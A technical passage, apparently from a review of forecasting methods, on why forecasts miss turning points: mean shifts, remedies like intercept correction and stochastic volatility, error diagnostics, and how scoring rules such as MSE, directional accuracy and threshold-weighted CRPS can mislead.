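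Chronos-2 came closest to the right number of violations on average, but all three uncalibrated models failed much worse than GJR-GARCH on individual series and understated severe losses by more. Chronos-2 and TimesFM give no quantile below 10%, so the researchers had to extrapolate the 1% threshold from a fitted bell-shaped curve with fat tails, and this extrapolation may account for part of the error.

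Jheng and colleagues put more weight on the banking regulators' traffic-light test, in which a model gets a green light if it has no more than four violations in 250 days. Chronos-2 and GJR-GARCH each got a green light 90% of the time, and calibrated Chronos-2 got one 96.7% of the time. Four violations in 250 days is a rate of 1.6%, so a model can pass even if its violation rate is 50% above the 1% target. The 96.7% figure also seems to rest on a small sample. The published violation rates are consistent with about 400 forecasts per series for Chronos-2 and about 150 for the calibrated version, although the test period has roughly 2,000 trading days. With 150 forecasts, one extra violation changes the rate by two-thirds of a percentage point.

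An average violation rate also reveals little about timing. A threshold that never moved could have the right number of violations over eight years, with nearly all of them in a crisis. In this test, violations clustered in March 2020 and February 2022, and every model had too many in both crises. The calibrated models recovered faster, within days of the first cluster according to the researchers. Overall, the foundation models set reasonable thresholds for markets they had probably seen little of in training, but there is only weak evidence that they follow changing risk better than a GARCH model.

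### Why a shift in the mean does the most damage

In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, Clements and Hendry (2008) use the term "forecast failure" for errors that a model's past record gave no reason to expect, as distinct from poor forecasts of a series that is simply volatile. They attribute forecast failure mainly to location shifts, which are structural breaks in the average level of a series or in the long-run relationship between several series.

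They reach this conclusion partly by ruling out other causes. In a stable economy, a model that omits an important variable forecasts about as badly as it fits the past, so its poor forecasts are no surprise. The same is true of a model with imprecise estimates. But a model that described the past exactly will still fail if the mean then shifts.

The AR(1) shows why. If its mean moves from $\mu$ to $\mu^*$ and the forecaster goes on using the old one, the error one period ahead is

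$$y_{t+1}-\hat{y}_{t+1}=(1-\phi)(\mu^*-\mu)+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The first term is a constant, so it pushes every error the same way. Suppose instead that the mean stays put and $\phi$ changes to $\phi^*$. The error becomes

$$y_{t+1}-\hat{y}_{t+1}=(\phi^*-\phi)(y_t-\mu)+\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

and because the series spends time both above and below its mean, the extra term averages zero. With shocks of variance 1, even a drop in $\phi$ from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the MSE by only 12%. A shift in the mean from 2 to 5 raises it by 36%.

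Clements and Hendry demonstrated the difference by simulating two linked series. In one run they changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by between 30 and 100 times the standard deviation of the shocks, but kept the long-run means the same. The series looked almost identical to the originals. In another run they moved only the means, by three standard deviations, and the break was obvious.

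### A mean that moves from 2 to 5

Suppose an AR(1) series with $\phi=0.8$ has always had a mean of 2 and is now at 2 when its mean moves to 5. Without new shocks, the series covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 5 each month. The old model's forecast for the next month is still $2+0.8(y_t-2)$.

| Months since the shift | Series | Old model's forecast for next month | Its error | Persistence error, 1 month ahead | Persistence error, 12 months ahead |
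|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +2.79 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.48 | +0.60 | +0.48 | +2.24 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 3.42 | +0.60 | +0.25 | +1.14 |
| 8 | 4.50 | 4.00 | +0.60 | +0.10 | +0.47 |
| 12 | 4.79 | 4.24 | +0.60 | +0.04 | +0.19 |

The old model's one-month-ahead forecasts remain 0.6 too low on average, however long the forecaster waits. The error grows at longer horizons because the forecasts move back toward the old mean. At horizon $h$ the average error is $3(1-0.8^h)$, which is about 1.8 at four months and 2.8 at twelve. Once the series has reached 5, the model wrongly predicts a turning point every month, forecasting 4.4 for the next month, 3.2 in four months and 2.2 in a year.

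Persistence starts with the same errors because it also fails to predict the shift, but its errors fade as the series settles because it has no built-in mean to return to. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, derive this contrast for systems of many variables, where the naive method carries forward the latest growth rate. They write that this method "does not really 'forecast'" but tracks outcomes after the event.

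If the series were output growth and its mean moved from 2 to −1, the shift would produce a turning point in output itself. The old model's growth forecasts would be too high by the same 0.6, 1.8 and 2.8 points. A neural network can make the same mistake if it learned from its training data that high or low values soon return to the old average.

GARCH models have the same weakness, as Clements and Hendry point out, because they return to a fixed long-run variance. Suppose the long-run variance in the earlier example rises from 1 to 4 and nobody refits the model. The large returns push the model's variance estimate up, but only to 3 on average, and its long-range forecasts still return to 1.

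In Britain, for example, banks began paying interest on current accounts after a change in the law in 1984, and people then wanted to hold far more M1, the measure of money that includes these accounts. Clements and Hendry describe a four-variable model of M1 that fitted the past well and had a money equation that had been stable for almost a decade. From mid-1985 to mid-1989, it repeatedly forecast that inflation-adjusted M1 would fall in the next quarter, during the fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes lay outside its 95% ranges. When they rewrote the same estimated model in terms of changes, which removes the fixed average, the bias disappeared. The original model lacked the interest rate on M1 itself, and adding it might have avoided the failure, so whether an event counts as a structural break depends partly on what the model contains.

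A single large error isn't enough to distinguish a shift in the mean from a large shock, but the errors that follow can help. After a large GARCH shock, the next movement is likely to be large but can be in either direction, whereas errors after a shift in the mean tend to have the same sign.

### Remedies and their cost

All the remedies make forecasts depend more on recent data, and recent data contain noise as well as news.

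**Shorter windows** of recent data help a refitted model adjust faster to a new mean. Suppose a series jumps from 2 to 5. A year later, an average over the past 120 months is only 2.3, while an average over the past 24 months is 3.5. In calm periods, the shorter window is less accurate. For the AR(1) with shocks of standard deviation 1, a 24-month average typically misses the true mean by 0.92, compared with 0.45 for a 120-month average.

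Jheng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they changed the calibration window in their market-risk test. Cutting the window from 250 days to 125 made the thresholds respond faster but added noise, and extending it to 500 made them smoother but slower to adapt after a break. Short windows are a further problem for learned forecasters because recessions are so rare that the window may not contain one.

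**Intercept correction.** Here the forecaster leaves the model alone and adds its latest error to the next forecast. In the example, the latest error is $0.6+\varepsilon_t$, so adding it cancels the 0.6. But it also copies an old shock into the forecast, as the nearest-neighbour rule did, so the corrected error, $\varepsilon_{t+1}-\varepsilon_t$, has twice the variance of a single shock. Averaging the last four errors keeps most of the benefit and adds much less noise. The table gives the MSE one month ahead when the shocks have variance 1 and the series has settled at its new mean:

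| | No shift | After a shift from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Persistence | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Old model plus its last error | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Old model plus the average of its last four errors | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Here, correcting the forecast by the last error alone is worse than leaving it uncorrected, even after the shift. The correction would help only if the shocks had a standard deviation below 0.6.

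Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, tested intercept correction, which adds the last forecast error to the next forecast, on British data. They fitted a simple autoregression to year-on-year GDP growth up to the end of 2007 and forecast each of the next 14 quarters one quarter ahead. The uncorrected forecasts were too high by 1.13 percentage points on average. The correction cut this to 0.10 and reduced the RMSE from 1.65 to 0.98, compared with 1.61 for a persistence forecast.

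For unemployment between 2009 and 2014, the correction raised the RMSE of a two-variable model from 0.90 to 1.10 percentage points, because unemployment had no shift to correct for. That comparison has only six annual forecasts, but Castle and colleagues repeated it for 1944–49 and 1975–80, when the unemployment rate did shift, and found that methods that adapt quickly beat the standard models. The GDP test used figures published in July 2011, not those available each quarter. A forecaster at the time could have mistaken a faulty first estimate for a break, and adding the last forecast error would then have made the next forecast worse.

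The increase in error also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Clements and Hendry cite a study of the Norwegian central bank's model over 12 quarters. When both methods forecast the whole period from its start, the bank's model was more accurate than a naive rule that adapts quickly. When the researchers split the period into three and made fresh forecasts for each part, the naive rule was more accurate because it could adjust to any earlier shift each time.

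**Time-varying parameters.** A forecaster can let the coefficients drift a little each period instead of choosing a window. Economists mostly do this in vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast several variables from the past values of all of them. The number of parameters grows quickly as variables are added. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović, 2025) includes a model with only five variables and two lags that has 55 coefficients, ten terms for the links between shocks and five volatilities. If all 70 can vary independently, they can fit noise as easily as real change.

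*Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* (2025) keeps its autoregressive coefficients fixed because letting so many of them vary would add significant estimation error. It also cites evidence from Sims and Zha that US data show clear changes in volatility but very little change in the coefficients.

Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues propose a compromise in which a few common factors move all of a model's coefficients together. They prove that, in a broad class of economic models with stable outside influences, the coefficients of a linear VAR-type model drift if and only if the underlying economy is non-linear. Drifting coefficients may therefore mean that a linear model is approximating a non-linear economy, rather than that behaviour or policy has changed. In that case, the same few shocks drive all the drift, which is why they use common factors.

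In a back-test on US data from 1980 to mid-2013, a version with five lags forecast inflation significantly better than the standard drifting VAR at every horizon. Its output growth forecasts were not significantly better, and its interest-rate forecasts were somewhat worse. Under this theory, flexible learned forecasters may have an advantage because a network can fit a curve directly, but only if the training data cover enough of that curve.

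It is still unclear whether drifting coefficients improve forecasts. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) compared a VAR with drifting coefficients and changing volatility against one with constant coefficients. The estimates favoured the drifting model, but the 90% confidence band ran from 18% better to 14.4% worse.

**Stochastic volatility.** This remedy deals with the size of shocks and leaves the mean alone. In GARCH, past returns fix tomorrow's variance exactly. With stochastic volatility, the variance receives random shocks of its own. In the version that Chopin, Fulop and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, use, the logarithm of each variable's shock variance $\lambda_t$ follows a random walk:

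$$\log\lambda_t=\log\lambda_{t-1}+e_t.$$

The model is fitted by dividing each squared error by the variance at that date, so turbulent months influence the coefficients less than quiet ones. Forecast ranges also widen when shocks grow. Chopin and colleagues cite earlier work by Clark in which letting the variance change over time materially improved real-time forecasts of the full distribution.

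Stochastic volatility adds computing time. Doubling the number of variables multiplies the work by 64 with a basic method and by 16 with the best current methods. The extra flexibility also lets one unusual month in a calm period widen the forecast range for some time afterwards. If the mean has moved, the model can treat the shift as higher volatility. In the example, errors that average 0.6 with shocks of standard deviation 1 look much like unbiased errors of standard deviation 1.17, so the model can widen its forecast range and leave the centre in the wrong place.

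High volatility also reduces the benefit of correcting for a shift. Once an AR(1) has settled at its new mean, persistence forecasts better than the old model at every horizon if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the series, and worse at every horizon if it is smaller. With shocks of standard deviation 1, the series has a standard deviation of 1.67, so persistence is more accurate after a shift of 3 points. Doubling the shocks raises the standard deviation of the series to 3.33, and the old model is then more accurate even though its mean is wrong by 3 points.

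## Error analysis: what the pattern of misses reveals and how scoring can hide it

A model may miss a turning point by a wide margin because the event was unforeseeable, or because the model relied on an outdated average, fitted noise or lacked useful data. Analysts can often tell these causes apart from a long record of errors, but not from a single one.

Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, list four properties of the errors, $e=y-\hat y$, of an ideal forecast under squared error. The errors average zero. One-period-ahead errors are uncorrelated over time, and $h$-period-ahead errors are correlated over at most $h-1$ periods. The variance of the errors never shrinks as the horizon grows. All four properties follow from the fact that nobody can predict the errors of an ideal forecast from data available when it was made.

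### A lag on the chart

The fault that people notice most easily is a forecast that trails the series. To measure the lag, find the shift $k$ at which forecast and past outcome correlate most:

$$k^*=\arg\max_k\ \mathrm{corr}(\hat y_t,\,y_{t-k}).$$

A value of 0 means the forecast moves with the outcome, and a value of 1 means it follows one period behind. For the made-up factory index, the forecast has a correlation of 0.89 with the same month's outcome and 0.95 with the previous month's, so $k^*=1$.

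A lag is easy to miss on a long chart. *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network whose forecasts of Goldman Sachs shares looked almost perfect over the whole test period, but a view of a few days at a time showed them trailing the price. *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast* (Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta, 2020) reports a similar problem with a recurrent network that predicted magnetic storms around the Earth up to six hours ahead. The network's RMSE and correlation were comparable to the latest published results, but on a chart its forecasts behaved much like a persistence forecast.

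A one-step lag alone does not prove that a model is faulty, because the ideal forecast of a random walk has the same lag, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out. The ideal AR(1) forecast also lags. With $\phi=0.8$, its correlation is 1 with the latest value but only 0.8 with the next.

It is better to check whether the predicted change, $\hat y_{t+1}-y_t$, correlates with the actual change. If it does not, the model adds nothing to a persistence forecast, although the change may not have been predictable from the data. To show that the model is at fault, a critic needs another model that forecasts better from the same data, or a known variable that predicts the errors. The lag in the storm forecasts is more suspicious than the one in the share price forecasts, because the solar wind causes the storms and the network had measurements of it.

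Many studies don't compare their forecasts with persistence. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, name this omission as one of three common practices that inflate the apparent accuracy of stock-index forecasts, along with smoothing the test data and reporting only the best of many training runs. They write that the three together can make a forecast no better than persistence appear to cut the error by 30–40%.

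### Spread and slope

The variance ratio compares how widely forecasts and outcomes vary:

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

Since even ideal forecasts are under-dispersed, a low ratio has two possible explanations, an unpredictable series or a timid model.

A regression of outcome on forecast can separate the two. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed fitting

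$$y_t=\alpha+\beta\,\hat y_t+v_t$$

and testing whether $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between forecast and outcome, the slope is $\beta=\rho/\sqrt{R}$. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts vary too little for the information they contain, and a slope below 1 means that they vary too much. When the slope is 1, $R$ equals $\rho^2$.

The copying rule for the coin-toss walk shows that a forecast can move realistically without being useful. Its predicted changes vary as much as the actual changes, so $R=1$ for changes, but they are unrelated to the actual changes, so the slope is 0.

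The regression also splits the MSE into three parts:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\bigl(\bar y-\bar{\hat y}\bigr)^2+(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)+(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(y).$$

The first term comes from forecasts that are too high or too low on average, and the second from forecasts that vary too much or too little. A forecaster could remove both by adding a constant and rescaling, but the last term would remain.

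Mincer and Zarnowitz applied this to American business forecasts for 1953–63. One set of GNP forecasts had an MSE 18% higher than that of a simple extrapolation of past values. After they corrected both sets of predictions for bias and slope, the forecasts' MSE was 18% lower. The forecasts contained information that the extrapolation lacked, but a persistent tendency to forecast too low had hidden it.

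The slope depends on whether the regression uses levels or changes. In a growing economy, almost any sensible forecast of the level gets a slope near 1. One set of consumption forecasts had a slope of 0.94 for levels but only 0.53 for annual changes. Poor data may explain part of the shortfall, since forecasters had only a preliminary figure for the year they started from, and Mincer and Zarnowitz note that errors in such figures lower the slope.

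*Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) uses the regression and finds that, at longer horizons, the bank's forecasts vary less and the fitted line moves away from the ideal one. A slope is hard to estimate when the forecasts hardly vary, so long-horizon results need wide margins of error.

### Runs and predictable errors

A simple test for bias is to count the positive errors. If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that eight in a row have the same sign is 2 in 256, or 0.8%.

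Smaller biases take longer to detect. When the mean of the AR(1) moved from 2 to 5, the old model's forecasts became 0.6 too low on average. With shocks of standard deviation 1, about 73% of its errors are positive. A standard test of the average error needs about 11 months of data to have an even chance of detecting the shift, and the recession that caused it may be over by then.

Overlapping forecasts can also produce runs. Twelve-month-ahead forecasts made in successive months share eleven months of future shocks, so even ideal forecasts have long runs of same-signed errors. For forecasts $h$ months ahead, Diebold and Lopez suggest splitting the errors into $h$ series, each containing every $h$-th error, and applying a stricter test to each.

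*Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) tested American survey forecasts made since 1968. The inflation forecasts did very poorly and tended to be too low, while the forecasts of several other variables did much better. This pattern would arise if average inflation was rising and forecasters were slow to recognise it.

The most general diagnostic is to regress the errors on something the forecaster could have known, $z_t$:

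$$e_{t+h}=\gamma_0+\gamma_1 z_t+u_{t+h}.$$

If $\gamma_1$ differs from zero, the forecaster ignored useful information. In the earlier recession example, a credit indicator divided months with a 40% recession risk into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 70%. A forecaster who ignores the indicator predicts growth of 0.7% for both groups. Growth then averages 1.35 points above the forecast in the safer group and 1.35 points below it in the riskier one. The average error is zero, so a test for bias would not detect the problem, even though the indicator predicts the errors well.

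*Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) shows the same thing for quantile forecasts. In its simulations, forecasts that omit a relevant variable pass the basic Mincer–Zarnowitz test but fail a version that includes the variable.

A researcher who tests 20 unrelated indicators against the forecast errors at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to predict them, if the tests are independent. The researcher must also use the indicator values available when each forecast was made, because revised data can seem to predict errors that nobody could have avoided.

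### How much the worst periods matter

To see how far a score depends on a few dates, sort the squared errors from largest to smallest and calculate the share of the total in the first $m$:

$$S_m=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}e_{(i)}^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2}.$$

If errors are normally distributed with constant variance, the worst 5% of periods account for about 28% of the total squared error and the worst 10% for about 44%. A much larger share suggests bursts of volatility or unusually large misses around particular events. Large shocks are the likelier cause if every model has its worst errors on the same dates, but if only one model misses badly on those dates, the problem is probably in that model.

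Here are the diagnostics for the three forecasters of the made-up index, over months 3 to 12:

| | Made-up forecaster | Persistence | AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of highest correlation | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Variance ratio | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Slope of outcome on forecast | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Runs of same-signed errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Squared error from the worst two months | 81% | 30% | 41% |

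The other rows separate the three forecasters, but the lag and the runs do not. The made-up forecaster overshoots, and 32% of its squared error comes from the slope term, which rescaling would remove. Its two worst months are the ones just after the peak and the trough. The AR(1) has a nearly ideal slope, and its largest errors come in months 8 and 9, late in the decline. Ten months with one peak and one trough are far too little data for a real diagnosis, and many studies of recessions have not much more.

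### Four causes and their signatures

| Diagnostic | Irreducible uncertainty | Structural break | Overfitting | Neglected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of highest correlation | Often equal to the horizon | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | Often longer than for a better-informed rival |
| Variance ratio $R$ | Below 1, equal to $\rho^2$ | Can change at the break | Above $\rho^2$ | Can equal $\rho^2$, but below a better-informed rival's |
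| Regression of outcome on forecast | $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$ | Intercept shifts at the break | Slope below 1 | Can still give $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$ |
| Runs of same-signed errors | Only from overlapping horizons | A long run from one date | Few | Likely if the missing variable moves slowly |
| Errors predictable from known data | No | Yes, from recent errors | Yes, from the size of the predicted move | Yes, from the missing variable |
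| Worst periods | Large shocks, for all models | After the break | Spread over calm and turbulent periods | When the missing variable moves sharply |
| Error on new data | Close to training error, unless volatility rises | Rises at the break | Much higher from the start | Close to training error |

A forecaster can have several of these problems at once. If a network overfits and the series then breaks, its forecasts will show both a slope below 1 and a long run of errors. Retraining from different random starting points helps identify overfitting, because a network that has fitted noise often gives quite different forecasts each time. Sitaula and Opitz also train each configuration 30 times, so that they can report the whole range of results. If the scores of retrained networks are normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to 5% of their average, the best of 30 will look about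 10% better than a typical one.

All these signatures assume that the forecaster was trying to minimise squared error. Patton and Timmermann, in *Properties of Optimal Forecasts*, show that an optimal forecast can violate every standard property if the loss function penalises over- and under-prediction differently and the series is non-linear. Someone who deliberately forecasts the 10% quantile of growth should see positive errors 90% of the time.

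### The same MSE for very different forecasts

Suppose an index is at 100 for four periods and at 90 for the next four, and several forecasters each predict all eight values in advance.

| Forecast | MSE | Mean absolute error | Largest one-period fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall: 100, 100, 98, 96, 94, 92, 90, 90 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Full drop, one period late | 12.5 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Full drop, two periods late | 25 | 2.5 | 10 |
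| Flat at 95 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Full drop, three periods late | 37.5 | 3.75 | 10 |
| Flat at 100 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

The flat forecast of 95 is wrong by 5 in every period, so its MSE is 25. The forecast whose drop comes two periods late is exactly right in six periods and wrong by 10 in the other two, so its MSE is also $200/8=25$. Here MSE does not distinguish a forecast with no fall from one with the right fall at the wrong time. The mean absolute error of the late drop is half that of the flat forecast. If the drop comes three periods late, its MSE is higher than the flat forecast's, but its mean absolute error is still lower.

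The result also depends on how many calm periods the researcher includes in the test. With equal stretches before and after the fall, a forecast that drops late has a lower MSE than a flat forecast at the midpoint if the delay is less than a quarter of the test period. Over 40 periods, the forecast could drop nine periods late and still have the lower MSE.

Economists usually score growth rather than levels, and this changes the ranking again. In changes, the outcome has a single −10 among seven values. A forecast of no change misses it and has a total squared error of 100. A forecast that puts the drop on the wrong date is penalized twice, like the mistimed dip in the earlier example, for a total of 200. That total is the same whether the drop is one period late or three, so the forecast of no change beats both. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* notes that the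 same effect makes more detailed weather models hard to evaluate, because finer detail creates more opportunities to put something in the wrong place.

Smoothing the test data also hides turning points. A centred three-month average lowers the peak of the made-up factory index from 108 to 106.3 and raises its trough from 96 to 97.7. A smooth forecast then appears more accurate than it would against the unsmoothed index. Sitaula and Opitz warn that errors measured against such a target describe the fit to the smoothed series, not to actual prices.

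Green and colleagues recommend keeping MSE as the main criterion and, among models with nearly the same MSE, choosing the one whose forecasts best match the distribution of outcomes. Across their nine benchmarks, accepting an MSE up to 5% higher improved the match by a median of 17.3%. This guards against flat forecasts but not late ones. In the eight-period example, a forecast of 90 for four periods and then 100 for four matches the distribution perfectly but has an MSE of 100.

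### Scoring direction and timing

Directional accuracy is the share of periods in which a forecast gets the sign of the change right. *BITS* (2026), a benchmark for irregularly spaced series, reports it alongside ordinary error measures. The measure can be misleading when a series mostly moves in one direction. If output grows in 90% of quarters, a forecaster who always predicts growth is right 90% of the time.

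Diebold and Lopez describe a test by Henriksson and Merton that gives no credit for always predicting growth. It adds the share of rises that the forecaster called correctly to the share of falls called correctly, and a forecast has value only if the sum exceeds 1. A forecaster who always predicts growth gets every rise right and every fall wrong, and so scores $1+0=1$.

Even this test can miss the problem at turning points. The forecaster of the made-up index correctly predicts five of the six rises and three of the four falls, and these proportions sum to 1.58. Both of its mistakes occur in months when the index changed direction. A rule that predicts the latest direction will continue does well on directional tests whenever rises and falls last a long time.

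To study turns directly, date them in both the forecast and the outcome and subtract:

$$\tau=t_{\text{forecast turn}}-t_{\text{actual turn}}.$$

A positive $\tau$ means the forecast turned late. The date of the actual turn is uncertain, by as much as three months in Bry and Boschan's coal series, so small differences in average timing mean little. The average also omits turns that the forecast missed and turns it predicted that did not occur.

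Dynamic time warping avoids dating turns by stretching the time axis of one series to fit the other. It pairs each point in the forecast with one or more points in the outcome, keeps the pairs in order, and chooses the pairing with the lowest total error:

$$\mathrm{DTW}(y,\hat y)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}(y_i-\hat y_j)^2.$$

In the eight-period example, every late drop has a DTW distance of zero because stretching removes the delay, while the flat forecast of 95 has a distance of 200. A low distance therefore means that the shape is right, but the timing may be too far off to be useful. Laperre and colleagues instead used warping to measure how far a forecast is shifted from the outcome, and their measure identified persistence forecasts. *BITS* also compares the number of change points in forecast and outcome, but a forecast that puts a drop in the wrong year can still score perfectly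 on that measure.

Researchers have also trained models on losses that reward the right shape and timing, a subject for the controlled experiments.

### Missed turns and false alarms

Let $H$ be the number of turns that a forecaster predicted correctly, $M$ the number missed and $F$ the number of false alarms. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{H}{H+M},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{H}{H+F}.$$

Recall is the share of real turns that the forecaster caught, and precision is the share of predicted turns that were real. Both leave out the many quiet periods that dominate an average error.

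The 1953–63 forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz studied show how these measures can differ. The counts below cover annual declines and combine all forecasters.

| | Declines | Caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 14 | 7 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Private investment | 12 | 9 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Industrial production | 13 | 12 | 6 | 92% | 67% |

The forecasters missed half of the declines in GNP but never predicted one that did not happen. They caught nearly all the declines in industrial production, which falls more often and more sharply, but also raised six false alarms. The samples are smaller than they look, since the 14 GNP declines come from eight sets of forecasts and could represent as few as two years of falling GNP.

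Scoring turning points requires a rule for how far a forecast turn can be from the real one. If the rule allows a gap of one month, the made-up forecaster has perfect precision and recall, and so does a one-month persistence forecast, which repeats the latest value and never anticipates a turn. A fair test of early warning counts only turns that the forecaster predicted before the data showed them.

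Counts also require a yes-or-no forecast, which discards information contained in a probability. Suppose recessions occur in 10% of quarters. A forecaster gives a 40% risk in one quarter out of five and 2.5% in the rest, and recessions occur at those rates. With a 50% cut-off, her recall is zero. Her Brier score, which is the average of $(p-r)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $r$ is 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise, is 0.0675. A forecaster who says 10% every quarter gets 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score reflects information in her forecasts that recall misses.

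### The forecaster's dilemma

If we judge who saw a crisis coming by comparing forecasts for the crisis period alone, we favour forecasters who always predict disaster.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part $\mu$, with variance 1/3, and noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster knew $\mu$ and forecast it, which was the best possible forecast. Another always forecast the long-run average of zero. An "extremist" also knew $\mu$ but always forecast $\mu + 2.5$.

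| Forecast | MSE, all outcomes | MSE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: $\mu$ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist: $\mu+2.5$ | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's MSE is ten times that of the ideal forecast. In the extreme cases alone, the extremist wins.

This happens because an extreme outcome usually combines a high $\mu$ with an unpredictable shock. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecast averages only 0.67, since a third of the variation is predictable. It falls short by 1.33, while the extremist overshoots by 1.17. An ideal forecaster therefore looks too mild when someone selects only cases with extreme outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who know they will be judged only after a crisis have a reason to exaggerate the risk, because nobody checks the years without one.

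Lerch and colleagues also found the effect in forecasts of US output growth from 1985 to mid-2011, which they made with the data available each quarter. They compared autoregressions (ARs) and VARs, each with and without drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility. They scored the full distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2dz.$$

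For every possible value $z$, the formula compares the forecast probability $F(z)$ that the outcome will be no higher than $z$ with what happened (1 if the outcome was no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise), then adds up the squared differences. Lower scores are better. The table gives results for forecasts one quarter ahead, and the last column uses a weighted version of the score that the next section explains.

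| Model | All quarters | Only quarters with growth below 0.1% | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 |
| AR, drifting | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 |
| VAR | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 |
| VAR, drifting | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 |

The drifting AR is the best model over all quarters. In the weak quarters alone, about a tenth of the sample, it does slightly worse than the plain AR, and 11% worse when forecasting four quarters ahead. For inflation, selecting the highest outcomes made all four models look better a year ahead than one quarter ahead. That is implausible, because a forecaster has more information one quarter before the event than a year before it.

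Many studies of learned forecasters report separate errors for "crisis periods". These figures can show which model had smaller errors in those months, but not which one a person should have trusted beforehand.

### Scores that emphasise bad outcomes fairly

The remedy is to keep every period in the test and put the emphasis on a range of possible values, chosen in advance. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this with a weight $w(z)$:

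$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2dz.$$

To emphasise contractions, set $w(z)=1$ for growth below zero and 0 elsewhere. The weight depends on $z$, not on the outcome $y$, so a forecaster who gives a high probability to a contraction is still penalised when growth is positive.

In the economy that grows by either 2.5% or −2%, this score comes to $2(1-p)^2$ in a recession and $2p^2$ in an expansion, where $p$ is the forecast probability of recession. Suppose the true risk is 10%:

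| Forecaster | Score in recessions only | Expected score, all periods |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, $p=10\%$ | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| Alarmist, $p=90\%$ | 0.02 | 1.46 |

An alarmist forecaster wins easily if only recessions are scored and loses badly if all periods are. A score is called proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe, and the threshold-weighted CRPS is proper. Multiplying an ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, because the best strategy is then to forecast as if the crisis were certain.

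If a test period contains no recession, threshold weighting gives the best score to the forecaster who assigned recession the lowest probability, whether or not that probability was sensible. Lerch and colleagues found in simulations that weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at identifying the superior forecast, and that with very extreme thresholds they could favour the wrong one.

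For single-number forecasts, there is a weighted version of squared error. For outcomes below a threshold $t$, it is

$$s_t(x,y)=(t-y)_+^2-(t-x)_+^2-2(x-y)(t-x)_+,$$

where $x$ is the forecast and $(a)_+$ means $a$ if positive and 0 otherwise. With the threshold at zero growth, a forecast of +1 followed by −1 scores 1, and a forecast of −1 followed by +1 scores 3. A false alarm therefore costs three times as much as a miss of the same size, which is the wrong way round for anyone who fears an unexpected recession more than a needless warning.

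In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three neural networks with a physics-based weather model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022, and found that the ranking depended on the scoring method. When they scored only the records that occurred, the physics-based model was generally best. When they used the threshold-weighted squared error, it did considerably worse than all three networks at longer horizons.

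Precision and recall explain the reversal. The physics-based model predicted 53% of heat records, but only 35% of its record forecasts came true. The neural network Aurora predicted 27% of them, and 71% of its record forecasts came true. Biegert and colleagues link the networks' infrequent record forecasts to training on squared or absolute error. When they separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration, they found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes. Most of the difference in scores came from calibration, so a user could choose between more warnings and fewer false alarms without a more informative forecast.

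Researchers can avoid the dilemma if they select periods by the forecast. For example, they can take every quarter in which a forecaster put the risk of recession at 40% and check whether a recession occurred in about 40% of them. But the small sample makes this check imprecise. With ten such quarters, recessions would occur in two to six of them about 90% of the time, even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated and the quarters were independent.

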